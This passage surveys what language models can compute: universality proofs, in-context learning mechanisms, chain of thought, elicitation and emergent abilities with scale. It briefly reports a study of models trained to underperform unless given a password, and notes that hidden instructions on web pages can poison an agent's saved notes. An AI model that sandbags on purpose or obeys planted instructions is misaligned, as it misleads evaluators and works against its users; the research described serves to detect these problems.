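Small error rates matter because the computations are so long. With 1,000 symbols in the ring, imitating a single rightward move takes 998,004,000 calls to the model, or more than three years at a tenth of a second per call. If the model made one mistake in every billion calls, it would have about a 37% chance of completing the move without a mistake. Nobody would use a language model this way, and the researchers don't suggest it. The purpose of the construction is to prove that something is possible.

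### Whether the learned code does the computing

The random networks succeed only with a code that training has fitted to the rules, so the code, rather than the networks, may be performing the task. Philosophers have long had a similar dispute about when a physical object carries out a computation.

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every computation of a certain simple type. A rock, for example, passes through a series of physical states. Someone could label three successive states "3, 1, 2", "1, 3, 2" and "1, 2, 3", and under these labels the rock has run part of bubble sort. John Searle made a similar point about a wall implementing a word processor. David Chalmers and others replied that a real implementation must also be able to handle cases that didn't happen correctly. The labels on the rock don't determine what it would have done with the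 list 2, 3, 1.

The random networks meet this requirement. The code is complete before a computation starts and works for all 1,857 pairs, so it also gives correct results for starting strings that nobody has tried. The decoder can't be applying the rules by itself. A rule depends on two symbols, but the decoder translates one code at a time and must turn each symbol's code back into that symbol, so the random network has to combine the two symbols.

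But the training that produced the code used all 1,857 rules. With a list of 64 numbers for each of the 249 symbols, the code contains 15,936 adjustable numbers, or more than eight for every rule. The information about which answer belongs to which pair came from this training, not from the random weights. The failures of small networks don't show how much the network contributes, because one setting controlled both the size of the network and the length of the lists, and either could have been too small.

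"Untrained" therefore accurately describes the network but not the whole system. Random weights mix two codes in a way that is complicated enough for training to exploit, but this doesn't mean that the rules were present in the network from the start. Llama 4 also received the rules from outside, in its prompt. Its advantage is that people can write and read that prompt, which is good evidence for what Lewandowski and colleagues say about programmability.

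### Three senses of "can"

People disagree about what a language model can do partly because "can" has at least three meanings:

- **Possible for some input:** there is an input that would make the model do the task, whether or not anyone knows it.
- **Reachable by a known prompt:** someone has an input that makes the model do the task, or has a practical way to find one.
- **Done reliably:** with that input, the model succeeds nearly every time.

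The universality proofs show what is possible, which can be a very weak claim. For example, if a proof of the Collatz conjecture exists, a model that copies text can print it when given an input that contains the proof, but nobody knows what to put in that input.

People can translate algorithms they already know into a starting string for the Lag system. Lovelace's sentence fits this case well, since the users are the "we" who know how to order the machine. But in ordinary use of a language model, users often don't know an algorithm for what they want. Someone can ask for a French translation without being able to write down a procedure for translating. Schuurmans and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of a language model over a conventional computer. The proof of universality doesn't explain this advantage, because the table of four-word sequences is universal too.

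Lewandowski and colleagues sometimes infer too much from what is possible. They mention studies in which language models failed at planning, logic, mathematics or correcting their own errors, and argue that inherent computational limits cannot explain these failures. In their view, the failures show that nobody found the right prompt. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that no input could ever make a model plan, but a poor one to someone who tested a model in its normal setup and found it unreliable, because the lookup table could be excused in the same way.

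Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating unreliable performance as proof that a model lacks an ability. How much reliability matters depends on the task. If a prompt works one time in ten, the model is useless for running a payroll. But someone who can recognise a success has about a 90% chance of getting at least one in 22 independent attempts.

If "abilities" means whatever is possible for some input, the third premise is true, since what a fixed program can do never changes. But that isn't reassuring, because a universal computer can already do everything computable. The argument's conclusion follows only if the premise means that people will never get a fixed model to do anything new, which is false. Before Lewandowski and colleagues ran their search, they had no prompt that made Llama 4 apply all 1,857 rules. Afterwards they had one, with the same weights. Looking up pairs of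 symbols is a modest ability, though, and only experiments can show whether new prompts also bring out more useful ones.

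## How a model with frozen weights takes on new tasks

Language models can often do a task after reading a few examples of it in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This ability, called in-context learning, became widely known through GPT-3 in 2020. It is a practical test of the third premise, that a fixed program gains no new abilities.

### A rule from three examples

Suppose a user gives a model the pairs (1, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 9) in a prompt and asks which number goes with 5. In each pair, the second number is twice the first plus 1, so the answer is 11.

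A short conventional program can work this out too. Least squares, a method more than 200 years old, fits a straight line y = a + bx to a set of points by making the total of the squared errors as small as possible. With Σ meaning "add up over all n pairs", the formulas are

b = (nΣxy − Σx Σy) / (nΣx² − (Σx)²)

a = (Σy − bΣx) / n

For the three pairs, these give

b = (3 × 49 − 7 × 17) / (3 × 21 − 7²) = 28 / 14 = 2

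a = (17 − 2 × 7) / 3 = 1

and the prediction for 5 is 1 + 2 × 5 = 11. If the pairs are (1, 4), (2, 7) and (4, 13), the same routine finds the line y = 1 + 3x and answers 16. Neither rule appears in its code. Learning from input is therefore not peculiar to language models.

The routine can learn any straight line, but no other kind of rule. Given (1, 1), (2, 4) and (4, 16), where the second number is the square of the first, it returns about 20.7 for an input of 5 instead of 25. The programmer set that limit by choosing the formula. Nobody chose a corresponding limit for a language model, so researchers have to find out by experiment which rules it can learn.

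*Decoding In-Context Learning* (2023) used prompts very close to this example. Each listed two to eight points on a line, and the model had to give another. Both models tested made smaller errors when given more points. *From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) used a harder problem, with 50 examples that each had three input numbers, only one of which affected the output. Claude 3 Opus had an average error of 0.14, close to linear regression's 0.12. The average error was 2.26 for GPT-4 and 5.32 for random forest, a general-purpose statistical method.

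Linear regression had an advantage there because the data followed a line. On a wavy curve invented for the study, eight of the ten best methods were language models. The language models struggled with data from random neural networks, though they usually beat simple guesses such as the average of the examples.

### Attention heads that copy and heads that carry a task

The simplest known mechanism of in-context learning is the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern by copying. If a text contains the invented name "Zorb Quillon" and "Zorb" appears again, the model can predict "Quillon" even though the name was not in its training data. This takes two heads. The first records, at the position of "Quillon", that the previous token was "Zorb". When "Zorb" appears again, the second head, the induction head, uses that record to find the position and copies "Quillon" from it.

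Copying can't explain an answer that isn't in the prompt. For example, a model given "France: Paris, Australia:" should write "Canberra". In 2023, two research groups found attention heads whose combined output represents the task, which here is naming a country's capital. Researchers can save this output, which they call a function vector, and add it to the model's activations while it processes a prompt without examples. The model then still does the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that such transferable representations become active only at certain key tokens.

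*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the two kinds of head by disabling each in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. Each prompt contained ten examples of a task. Disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with over a billion weights, disabling the induction heads that did not also carry function vectors reduced accuracy little more than disabling random heads. Earlier studies had concluded that induction heads account for most in-context learning, partly because they measured it differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The two mechanisms are still related, since many function-vector heads began as induction heads during training.

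Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested models on a rule they are unlikely to have been trained on. The prompt gives sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, and asks for 3 + 3. A model that has inferred the rule answers 7. All six models in the study could do this to some extent, and all improved with more examples. Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, was right 33% of the time after four examples and 86% after 16.

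Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 through Gemma-2 in three stages:

1. In each example, the model has already computed the ordinary sum by the time it reads the equals sign. When a different number follows, one group of heads registers the mismatch.
2. At the last equals sign, a second group of heads looks back at the earlier answers, retrieves the mismatch and passes on "add 1".
3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum.

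When the researchers replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with their outputs on a prompt of correct sums, accuracy on the altered task fell from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads changed very little. Each head in the group supplies only part of the rule. For example, one raises the score of the next number up, and another lowers the score of the original number. The same mechanism contributes when the model adds in base 8 or shifts letters along the alphabet to decode a message.

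### Whether the network runs a regression

Another proposal is that a model solves the problem in its prompt by something like gradient descent, the method that adjusts weights in training. To see how attention could do this, take the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 8), where the output is a fixed multiple of the input. Start with a guess of 0 for the multiple and use a step size of 1/42. The first step changes the guess to

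(1 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 42 = 1

so the prediction for 5 is 5. The same prediction can be written as

(2 × (1 × 5) + 4 × (2 × 5) + 8 × (4 × 5)) / 42 = 5

In this form, the calculation weights each example's output by how well its input matches the new input, and adds up the results. An attention head similarly adds up information from earlier positions, weighted by how well they match the current one. Further steps give predictions of 7.5 and 8.75, approaching the correct answer of 10.

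*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the early evidence. In studies from 2022 and 2023, Akyürek, von Oswald and their colleagues showed that transformers trained on regression problems produced answers very close to those of gradient descent and related methods. Ahn and colleagues then showed that each layer in a stack can perform one step of such a method.

These networks had been trained only on regression. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that language models learn from ordinary text. They also examined a proof that relies on weights chosen by hand. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the proof would require more than 99.99% of the numbers in some weight tables to be zero, which is far from true of the real model. They then gave LLaMA the same eight examples in ten different orders, and its answers changed with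 the order. Plain gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. This is strong evidence against an exact match with plain gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out a rougher resemblance or a method that handles the examples one at a time.

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved a more general relation between prompts and weights. Within a transformer layer, reading some context has the same effect as leaving it out and making a particular small change to the weights. As an example with single numbers in place of tables, suppose attention passes on 2 without the context and 3 with it, and the next weight is 4. The result with the context is 4 × 3 = 12. Changing the weight to 6 gives the same result without the context, since 6 × 2 = 12.

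The computer never actually makes this change to the weights. The result also holds for any prompt and for random weights, so it can't by itself explain why a trained model learns from examples and an untrained one doesn't. But it undermines the assumption that fixed weights mean fixed behaviour, because a prompt can have exactly the same effect as an edit to the weights.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared several candidate methods with the behavior of 12 language models. The models predicted 75 kinds of sequence in which an unseen state changes by chance and affects the visible symbols, much as the weather affects whether a colleague carries an umbrella. As the sequences grew longer, the models' predictions generally approached the best that could be made by someone who knew the true probabilities. No single known algorithm matched the models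 in every setting, and the models' internal representations differed between kinds of sequence. Later layers did not use some of the information found in early layers, so finding a quantity inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and much larger ones may work differently.

### Learning a task or recognising it

A model given the prompt "cat → Katze; owl → Eule; dog →" answers "Hund" because it learned the word in training. The examples only indicate which task to do. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a group of theories that treat all in-context learning as retrieval of this kind.

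Some experiments support the retrieval view. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which models often classified texts correctly even when the examples in the prompt had random labels. If the labels hardly matter, the model can't be learning the task from them. But not every model ignores the labels. Smaller models tend to ignore them even when experimenters reverse them, so that good reviews count as "negative", while large enough models can learn even from labels whose meaning is unrelated to the task.

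Niu and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation by testing models on patterns of random tokens that were very unlikely to have occurred in the training text. The models could still continue the patterns, so they weren't just repeating text from training. But they did worse when the tokens were rare, whereas a copying program works equally well for every symbol. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a general symbolic algorithm.

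de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, is more sceptical. He argues that it meets the mathematical definition of learning, but his experiments found that models generalise poorly to unseen tasks and do much better on some tasks than on others that are formally similar. He attributes their successes to regularities in the prompt. Other experiments point elsewhere, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, notes that studies of in-context learning often contradict one another because the results depend on details of the set-up.

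Learning and retrieval are partly compatible explanations of how a model takes on a new task. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) separates a model's error in identifying a task from its error in generalising within that task. Its theory predicts that including more unusual tasks in training helps a model to identify unfamiliar ones later, but makes it generalise less well if training data are scarce.

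The sums that are too high by one also fall between the two views. Gemma-2 could already add, and training had produced the heads that detect a mismatch and pass it on, but the combination came from the prompt. Programmers also build most new programs by combining existing operations, so a new combination of old parts can be a new ability in practice.

### Why writing out the steps adds power

A language model has a fixed number of layers, and each layer uses the output of the one before. A model with 80 layers can perform at most 80 layers of calculation in sequence before it produces a token, however hard the question is. A chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, removes this limit because each new token goes back into the input and gets its own pass through the network. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the calculation behind the last one can be 80,000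 layers deep.

Writing down intermediate steps reduces how much a model has to work out at once. In a game with five cups in a row, a coin starts under cup 2, and someone swaps the cups' contents in this order: 1 and 2, 1 and 4, 3 and 5, 4 and 5. The coin moves to cup 1, then to 4, stays at 4, and ends at 5. A model that writes down the coin's position after each swap needs only the last position and the next swap to continue, while a model that has to answer at once must combine all the swaps in a single pass.

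The model can save time by working in parallel, merging neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on. Merging 1,000 swaps takes about ten rounds, and merging a million takes about 20. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this limit precise in work published in 2023. They proved that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of stages with enough parts working at once. Tracking the coin lies outside this class if a widely believed but unproved conjecture is true. With a chain of thought whose length may grow as a polynomial of the input length, such as its square or cube, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including sorting and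 finding the shortest route on a map.

The theorems assume a fixed number of layers, inputs of any length, and internal numbers whose precision grows only slowly with the length of the input. They don't settle whether a model can handle a list of 20 swaps in one pass, and a large model may be able to. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not produce them. Li and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small transformers on problems of this kind, including combining long series of rearrangements. Writing out the steps raised accuracy dramatically, especially in networks with few layers.

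Unlike the universality theorems for language models, these results apply to the usual way of generating text. They give a specific reason why asking a model to show its working can bring out an ability that asking for an immediate answer can't. But more text doesn't always help. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, treat a chain of thought as a division of a task into subtasks. In their analysis, a chain of thought helps if the subtasks are easier to learn and the prompt contains well-chosen examples of each.

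### Abilities found after release

Elicitation means finding the prompts, tools or further training that bring out what a model can do. In one of the best-known cases, in 2022, Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems they gave to an OpenAI model already in use. The model's accuracy on one set of problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7% with no change to its weights.

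Tools can make up for a weakness that prompting doesn't fix. Also in 2022, Gao and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex word problems containing very large numbers. The model solved about 23% of them when it wrote out its reasoning and did its own arithmetic, and about 61% when it wrote a short program for an interpreter to run. It could already translate the problems into code but needed the interpreter to compute the correct answers, so the higher score reflects the model and the tool together.

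Saved text can also give a system a kind of memory. The agent Voyager, for example, stores skills as code and retrieves them when they seem useful. In Reflexion, a model writes a critique of a failed attempt and reads it before trying again. The 2023 Reflexion paper reported that this raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from 80% to 91%.

Further training changes the weights, so it is harder to tell whether the training reveals an ability or creates one. In early 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on just 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. On the 30 problems of a demanding American mathematics competition, its score rose from 8 correct answers to 15. They then had the software add the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, and the score rose to 17. The last two answers came from elicitation alone. The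 other seven came after training, which may have taught the model some mathematics. But 1,000 problems are very few compared with what it had already read, and they may mainly have taught it to reason at length.

Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) tested how well training can reveal a hidden ability. They trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the full ability without the password. So a large gain from a little training suggests, but does not prove, that the model already had the ability.

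Another way to tell the difference is to give the original model many attempts, since an ability that seems absent after one attempt may only be unreliable. In 2025, Yue and colleagues used this method and found that models trained with rewards for correct answers did better on the first attempt, but that the original models solved more problems when both had many attempts. They concluded that the training had mostly made existing abilities more reliable. The same year, Liu and colleagues reported that longer training enabled a model to solve some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had. Further training can therefore make existing abilities more reliable or add new ones, depending on the task and on how long the training lasts.

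A developer's tests before release measure what the model does with the prompts, tools and number of attempts used. A good result shows that the model has an ability, but a poor result does not rule it out, because someone may later find a better method.

### The case that frozen models don't learn

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in-context learning suffers from "long-term memory loss". A model that has picked up the rule for the incorrect sums will go back to the ordinary ones in the next conversation unless someone supplies the examples again.

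Some researchers conclude that this isn't learning in the full sense, even if software keeps notes between conversations. In *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) compare such notes to a diary. Someone who writes down a lesson has to think to look it up, but can use it anywhere once they have absorbed it. However many notes an agent collects, every session starts with the same weights, so what the model can do without the notes doesn't change.

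They support this with a calculation about rules for combining things. Suppose that a hospital uses 20 treatments and has its own rule for combining any two of them. That makes 190 pairs. If the notes contain a pair, the model answers correctly. For a pair that is missing, suppose it infers the right answer from similar cases half the time. To reach 90% accuracy overall, the number of stored pairs n must satisfy

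n/190 + (1 − n/190) × 0.5 ≥ 0.9

so the notes must cover at least 152 pairs. A system that changes its weights might learn the underlying rule from far fewer, if the rule is simple. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of treatments, so the gap widens quickly.

The result depends on the model guessing unseen pairs badly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap disappears if the model can infer the rule from examples and answer 90% of the unseen pairs. They also say that no one has compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power. Existing comparisons have mixed results. One from 2026 found that storing an agent's reflections in the weights worked better than keeping them as text, especially on unfamiliar types of question. Others favoured retrieved text or found little difference.

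Part of this dispute is about the word "learn". The program that guesses coin tosses also has fixed instructions and keeps what it has learned in two stored numbers. Anyone who says that it learns would have to explain why storing numbers in a computer's memory counts as learning and storing sentences in a file doesn't. Xu and colleagues answer that an absorbed lesson remains available without the notes. This is a real difference, and it matters for an agent that meets thousands of unfamiliar cases and can't retrieve the right note for each.

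But this argument gives little support to the third premise. Xu and colleagues accept that a system with notes can improve substantially, and people use the whole system, not the weights alone. Notes can also preserve things nobody wanted the system to learn. If an agent automatically saves text from web pages, hidden instructions on one page can get into its notes and affect later sessions, even though the weights have not changed since release.

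## Whether new abilities appear as models grow

The argument's fourth premise is that a bigger or faster version of a program does the same thing, just more of it. Marks illustrated this with a man who loses money on every tomato he sells and buys a bigger truck. The premise is correct for bubble sort, where we can calculate exactly how much more the program can sort with extra computing power.

### Growth in a sorting program and in a network

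In the worst case, the smallest number starts at the end of the list and moves one place to the left in each pass. Sorting n numbers then takes n passes of n − 1 comparisons each, or about n² comparisons. That makes 999,000 comparisons for 1,000 numbers and 3,998,000 for 2,000. A computer with four times the power can therefore sort a list twice as long in the same time, and one with a million times the power can sort a list a thousand times as long, but the program still can't do anything except sort.

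To make a larger language model, developers set up a network with more weights and train it from random starting values. The training code may hardly change, but the result is a different function from prompts to next-token probabilities. Running the old weights on a faster computer would only give the same answers sooner, so speed alone adds no new abilities. Experiments are needed to find out whether greater size does.

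The average error in predicting the next token, which researchers call the loss, falls quite regularly as networks grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used formula for this, known as a scaling law. In simpler letters, it is

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and E is the error that remains however large N and D become. If α is 0.5, quadrupling N halves the middle term but doesn't change the last one, so developers normally increase both N and D. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) compare size, data and training time to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where a shortage of any one limits the result.

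As a model grows, its performance on a task can change much more abruptly than its loss. The fourth premise would be nearly right if people cared only about the loss, since a larger model makes the same kind of prediction with less error, but people use models for particular tasks.

### Abilities that smaller models lacked

GPT-3 came in several sizes, and its developers tested each on adding three-digit numbers. Ganguli and colleagues report these results:

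| Number of weights | Correct three-digit sums |
|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | Less than 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

They see no conflict between the smooth fall in loss and the sudden improvement at addition. Any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss changes slowly, just as daily weather varies more than seasonal averages.

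Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases and called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". One of their examples is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice tests on 57 subjects such as history and law. Models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Some techniques also worked only on large models. For example, asking for a chain of thought beat asking for an immediate answer only once models had around 100 billion weights.

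Results on a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how hard such gains were to foresee. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suspected its design or training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, after growing from 62 billion to 540 billion weights.

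"Emergent" can suggest that an ability is new, that it appears suddenly, and that nobody could have predicted it, but these are separate claims. Water in a kettle starts to boil quite suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict when. A child who grows five centimetres a year will one day be able to reach a high shelf. That ability is new, though the growth was gradual and a parent could have predicted the year. The fourth premise denies only that models gain new abilities as they grow, so evidence that abilities appear gradually or predictably would not support it.

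### How a test can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many sudden gains come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting a digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
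|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

The last column falls steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. Small tests make the rise look even more sudden. A model with a 0.03% success rate has about a 97% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on the four sizes of GPT-3 then available from OpenAI. They had the models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored only whole answers, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest model got more whole answers right than chance would predict.

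They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tests. More than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed from it appeared under one of two scoring methods: requiring an exact match, or giving full marks or none on a multiple-choice question. Combining the tests with about 40 scoring methods and about ten families of models also gave some 88,000 combinations in which a jump could appear by chance. Finally, the researchers created a jump on purpose. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct small photographs, which larger networks did with steadily less error. When the researchers counted a photograph as reconstructed only if the error fell below a cutoff, an "ability" appeared suddenly as the networks grew.

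GPT-3's improvement on three-digit sums looks much less abrupt when measured per digit. If answers have three digits and the model gets each one right or wrong independently, success rates of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. The largest model is also 13 times the size of the next one, so we can't tell how accuracy changed between those sizes.

But the formula is only a rough guide. According to *A survey on GPT-3* (2022), the largest model got 80.4% of three-digit sums right, 25.5% of four-digit sums and 9.3% of five-digit sums. If it had kept getting 93% of digits right, it would have scored about 75% on four-digit sums and 70% on five-digit sums. Its accuracy per digit evidently fell as the sums got longer, whereas the formula keeps p fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in real models are neither independent nor equally likely at every position.

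Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggested in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that, given this work, people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities. But the study itself states that nothing in it should be read as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and that the best measure may depend on what people want.

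For many tasks, people want the whole answer to be correct. Wayne Joubert's *Why do LLMs have emergent properties?*, a post on John D. Cook's mathematics blog, gives the example of a circuit that adds 1 to a number. If the circuit must handle every number from 0 to 255 correctly, one that handles only half of them fails. Likewise, an invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, even if the average number of wrong digits has been falling smoothly.

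The larger test set makes it harder to call the ability new. If small models solved a few sums, the ability was not strictly absent, and a defender of the fourth premise could say that the large model does the same thing better. This is true if "can" means that success is possible, but not if it means that the model succeeds reliably. The first reading also makes the premise very weak, because every language model gives some probability to every possible answer, so anything a larger model did could count as an improvement on an ability that smaller models already had.

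### Jumps that remain under other measures

Later studies looked for sudden changes with measures that have no cutoff. Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested models at many stages of training on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. One of their measures was the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the correct answer. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores

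(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.75

and a perfect model scores 0. The Brier score started to improve only once the models' loss on their training text had fallen below a certain level. The accuracy and the probability of the correct option followed the same pattern. So the all-or-nothing scoring of accuracy can't be the whole explanation on these tests.

Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small networks trained on addition from different random starting weights, and tested whether they could add longer numbers than those in training. The networks' results formed two clusters instead of spreading evenly, even when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the error on the worst token of each answer. This matters because developers usually can't afford to train a large model more than once. Suppose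 20% of training runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next. A developer who does one run at each size has a 64% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which would make the change look more abrupt than it is.

Some tasks need a network of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studied a retrieval task that a transformer can solve only if it has enough layers for the task's difficulty. The paper calls this "a very strong counterargument" to the idea that emergence is a mirage. The ability is new and depends on a threshold, but anyone who knows the required number of layers can predict when it becomes possible.

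Joubert also suggests how thresholds might arise in language models. A circuit that adds 1 to any number up to 255 needs only slightly more parts than one that stops at 127, yet it handles twice as many numbers. Similarly, a language model has a limited number of weights, which training divides among many tasks, and a larger model may suddenly have enough for a complete procedure. Joubert presents this as a plausibility argument, and one reader called his examples obvious facts that probably have nothing to do with language models. He concedes that models that add by many rules of thumb should improve more gradually, since each new rule covers a few more cases.

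The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside networks during a single training run, as in grokking. The review says it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives changes to the measure, the selection of test questions and the prompt, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it. The largest GPT-3 model scored 80.4% on three-digit sums with examples in the prompt but only 34.2% without them, so part of the gain with model size may have come from larger models making better use of examples.

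### Predicting abilities from smaller models

Developers would like to know what a model will be able to do before they pay to train it. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), by Gadre and colleagues, used smaller models to predict a larger model's average accuracy across many tasks fairly well, but its predictions for individual tasks were much less reliable. An average is useful to an investor, but someone who wants to know whether the next model can find security flaws needs a prediction for that task.

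Multiple-choice tests show why single tasks are difficult. A model's score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one, as in this made-up example:

| Model | Probability of the correct option | Probability of a tempting wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 0.08 | Right |
| Medium | 0.15 | 0.18 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.10 | Right |

The correct option becomes more likely at every step, but the medium model gets the question wrong because the wrong option gained even more. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models and 12 sets of questions in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). For about 90% of the questions in one science set, the log-probability of the correct answer closely followed the amount of computation used in training.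 That share fell to 40% when the researchers rescaled the probabilities so that only the listed options counted.

Switching to the smoother Brier score didn't restore the lost predictability. This qualifies the lead author's earlier work on the mirage, in which LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the same score. A smooth measure can remove the appearance of a jump without making a model's results on particular questions easy to predict.

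In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined each of the 46 tasks in Gadre and colleagues' data. Only 18 (39%) improved in a regular way as the loss fell. On the others, results were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, went up and down, or stayed flat before a breakthrough. A sudden gain is therefore only one of several ways a forecast can fail. Small details also mattered. Results on a test of common sense rose and fell in one laboratory's experiments but improved cleanly in another's, which used a different number of answer options, among other differences.

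Some of this unreliability may come from poor technique. Lourie and colleagues (2026) attribute it to hyperparameters, settings chosen before training, such as the step size η, to which small networks are very sensitive. When the researchers tried four or 16 combinations at each size, they couldn't find a scaling law. With 64 it became visible, and with 256 it was accurate. They fitted it to networks with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million, less than a six-hundredth of the size of GPT-3.

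Such a law predicts the loss. To infer abilities from the loss, Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. This is useful for comparing two designs, since the one with the lower loss should also be more capable. It is less useful for forecasting, because developers need an existing model with the same loss to compare with, and the largest new models reach losses that no earlier model has reached. The tipping points that Du and colleagues found have a similar drawback, because performance on a test follows the loss only after the loss has passed the tipping point.

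### What emergence means in complexity science

The word "emergence" is much older than language models. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that AI researchers have misapplied it to sudden gains in test scores and to abilities that nobody specifically trained a model to have.

In complexity science, a property of a system is emergent if it allows a new, much shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. A complete description of a litre of water would list the position and momentum of every molecule. Engineers instead use the equations of fluid dynamics, which contain only bulk quantities such as pressure and density. An emergent property in this sense need not appear suddenly. The physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which Wei and colleagues also cite, is about this kind of change in description.

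Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex structure. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed, although no one designed its silicon and oxygen atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes its structure from a complicated environment, as living things do through evolution and language models do through training text. Claims of emergence need more evidence in these systems, because training adjusts every weight separately and can build an ability piece by piece. The more the training text contains about the world, the less surprising it is that a model can do many things.

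Some researchers are unconvinced by comparisons between jumps in test scores and melting ice. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas "scale" stands for billions of weights and an enormous collection of text. A jump in performance also doesn't show that the system has reorganised internally. A sorting program without its final loop fails on most lists, and adding the loop makes it work on all of them, but nobody would call that emergence. To show emergence, researchers therefore have to look inside the network for a shorter description that explains what it does.

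By this standard, the small network that adds by turning circles is a good candidate for emergence, because researchers could describe nearly everything it did in terms of five circles. The evidence for language models is weaker. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to have formed an internal picture of the board. They note that a later study described this picture as a bag of heuristics, and that there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose its moves.

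The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues instead that the abilities of neural networks are as emergent as anything in physics or biology, because they belong to the whole network and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. He also points to how sensitive training is to the starting weights. One study found that changing a single weight by about one part in ten billion could affect the outcome as much as choosing all of them afresh.

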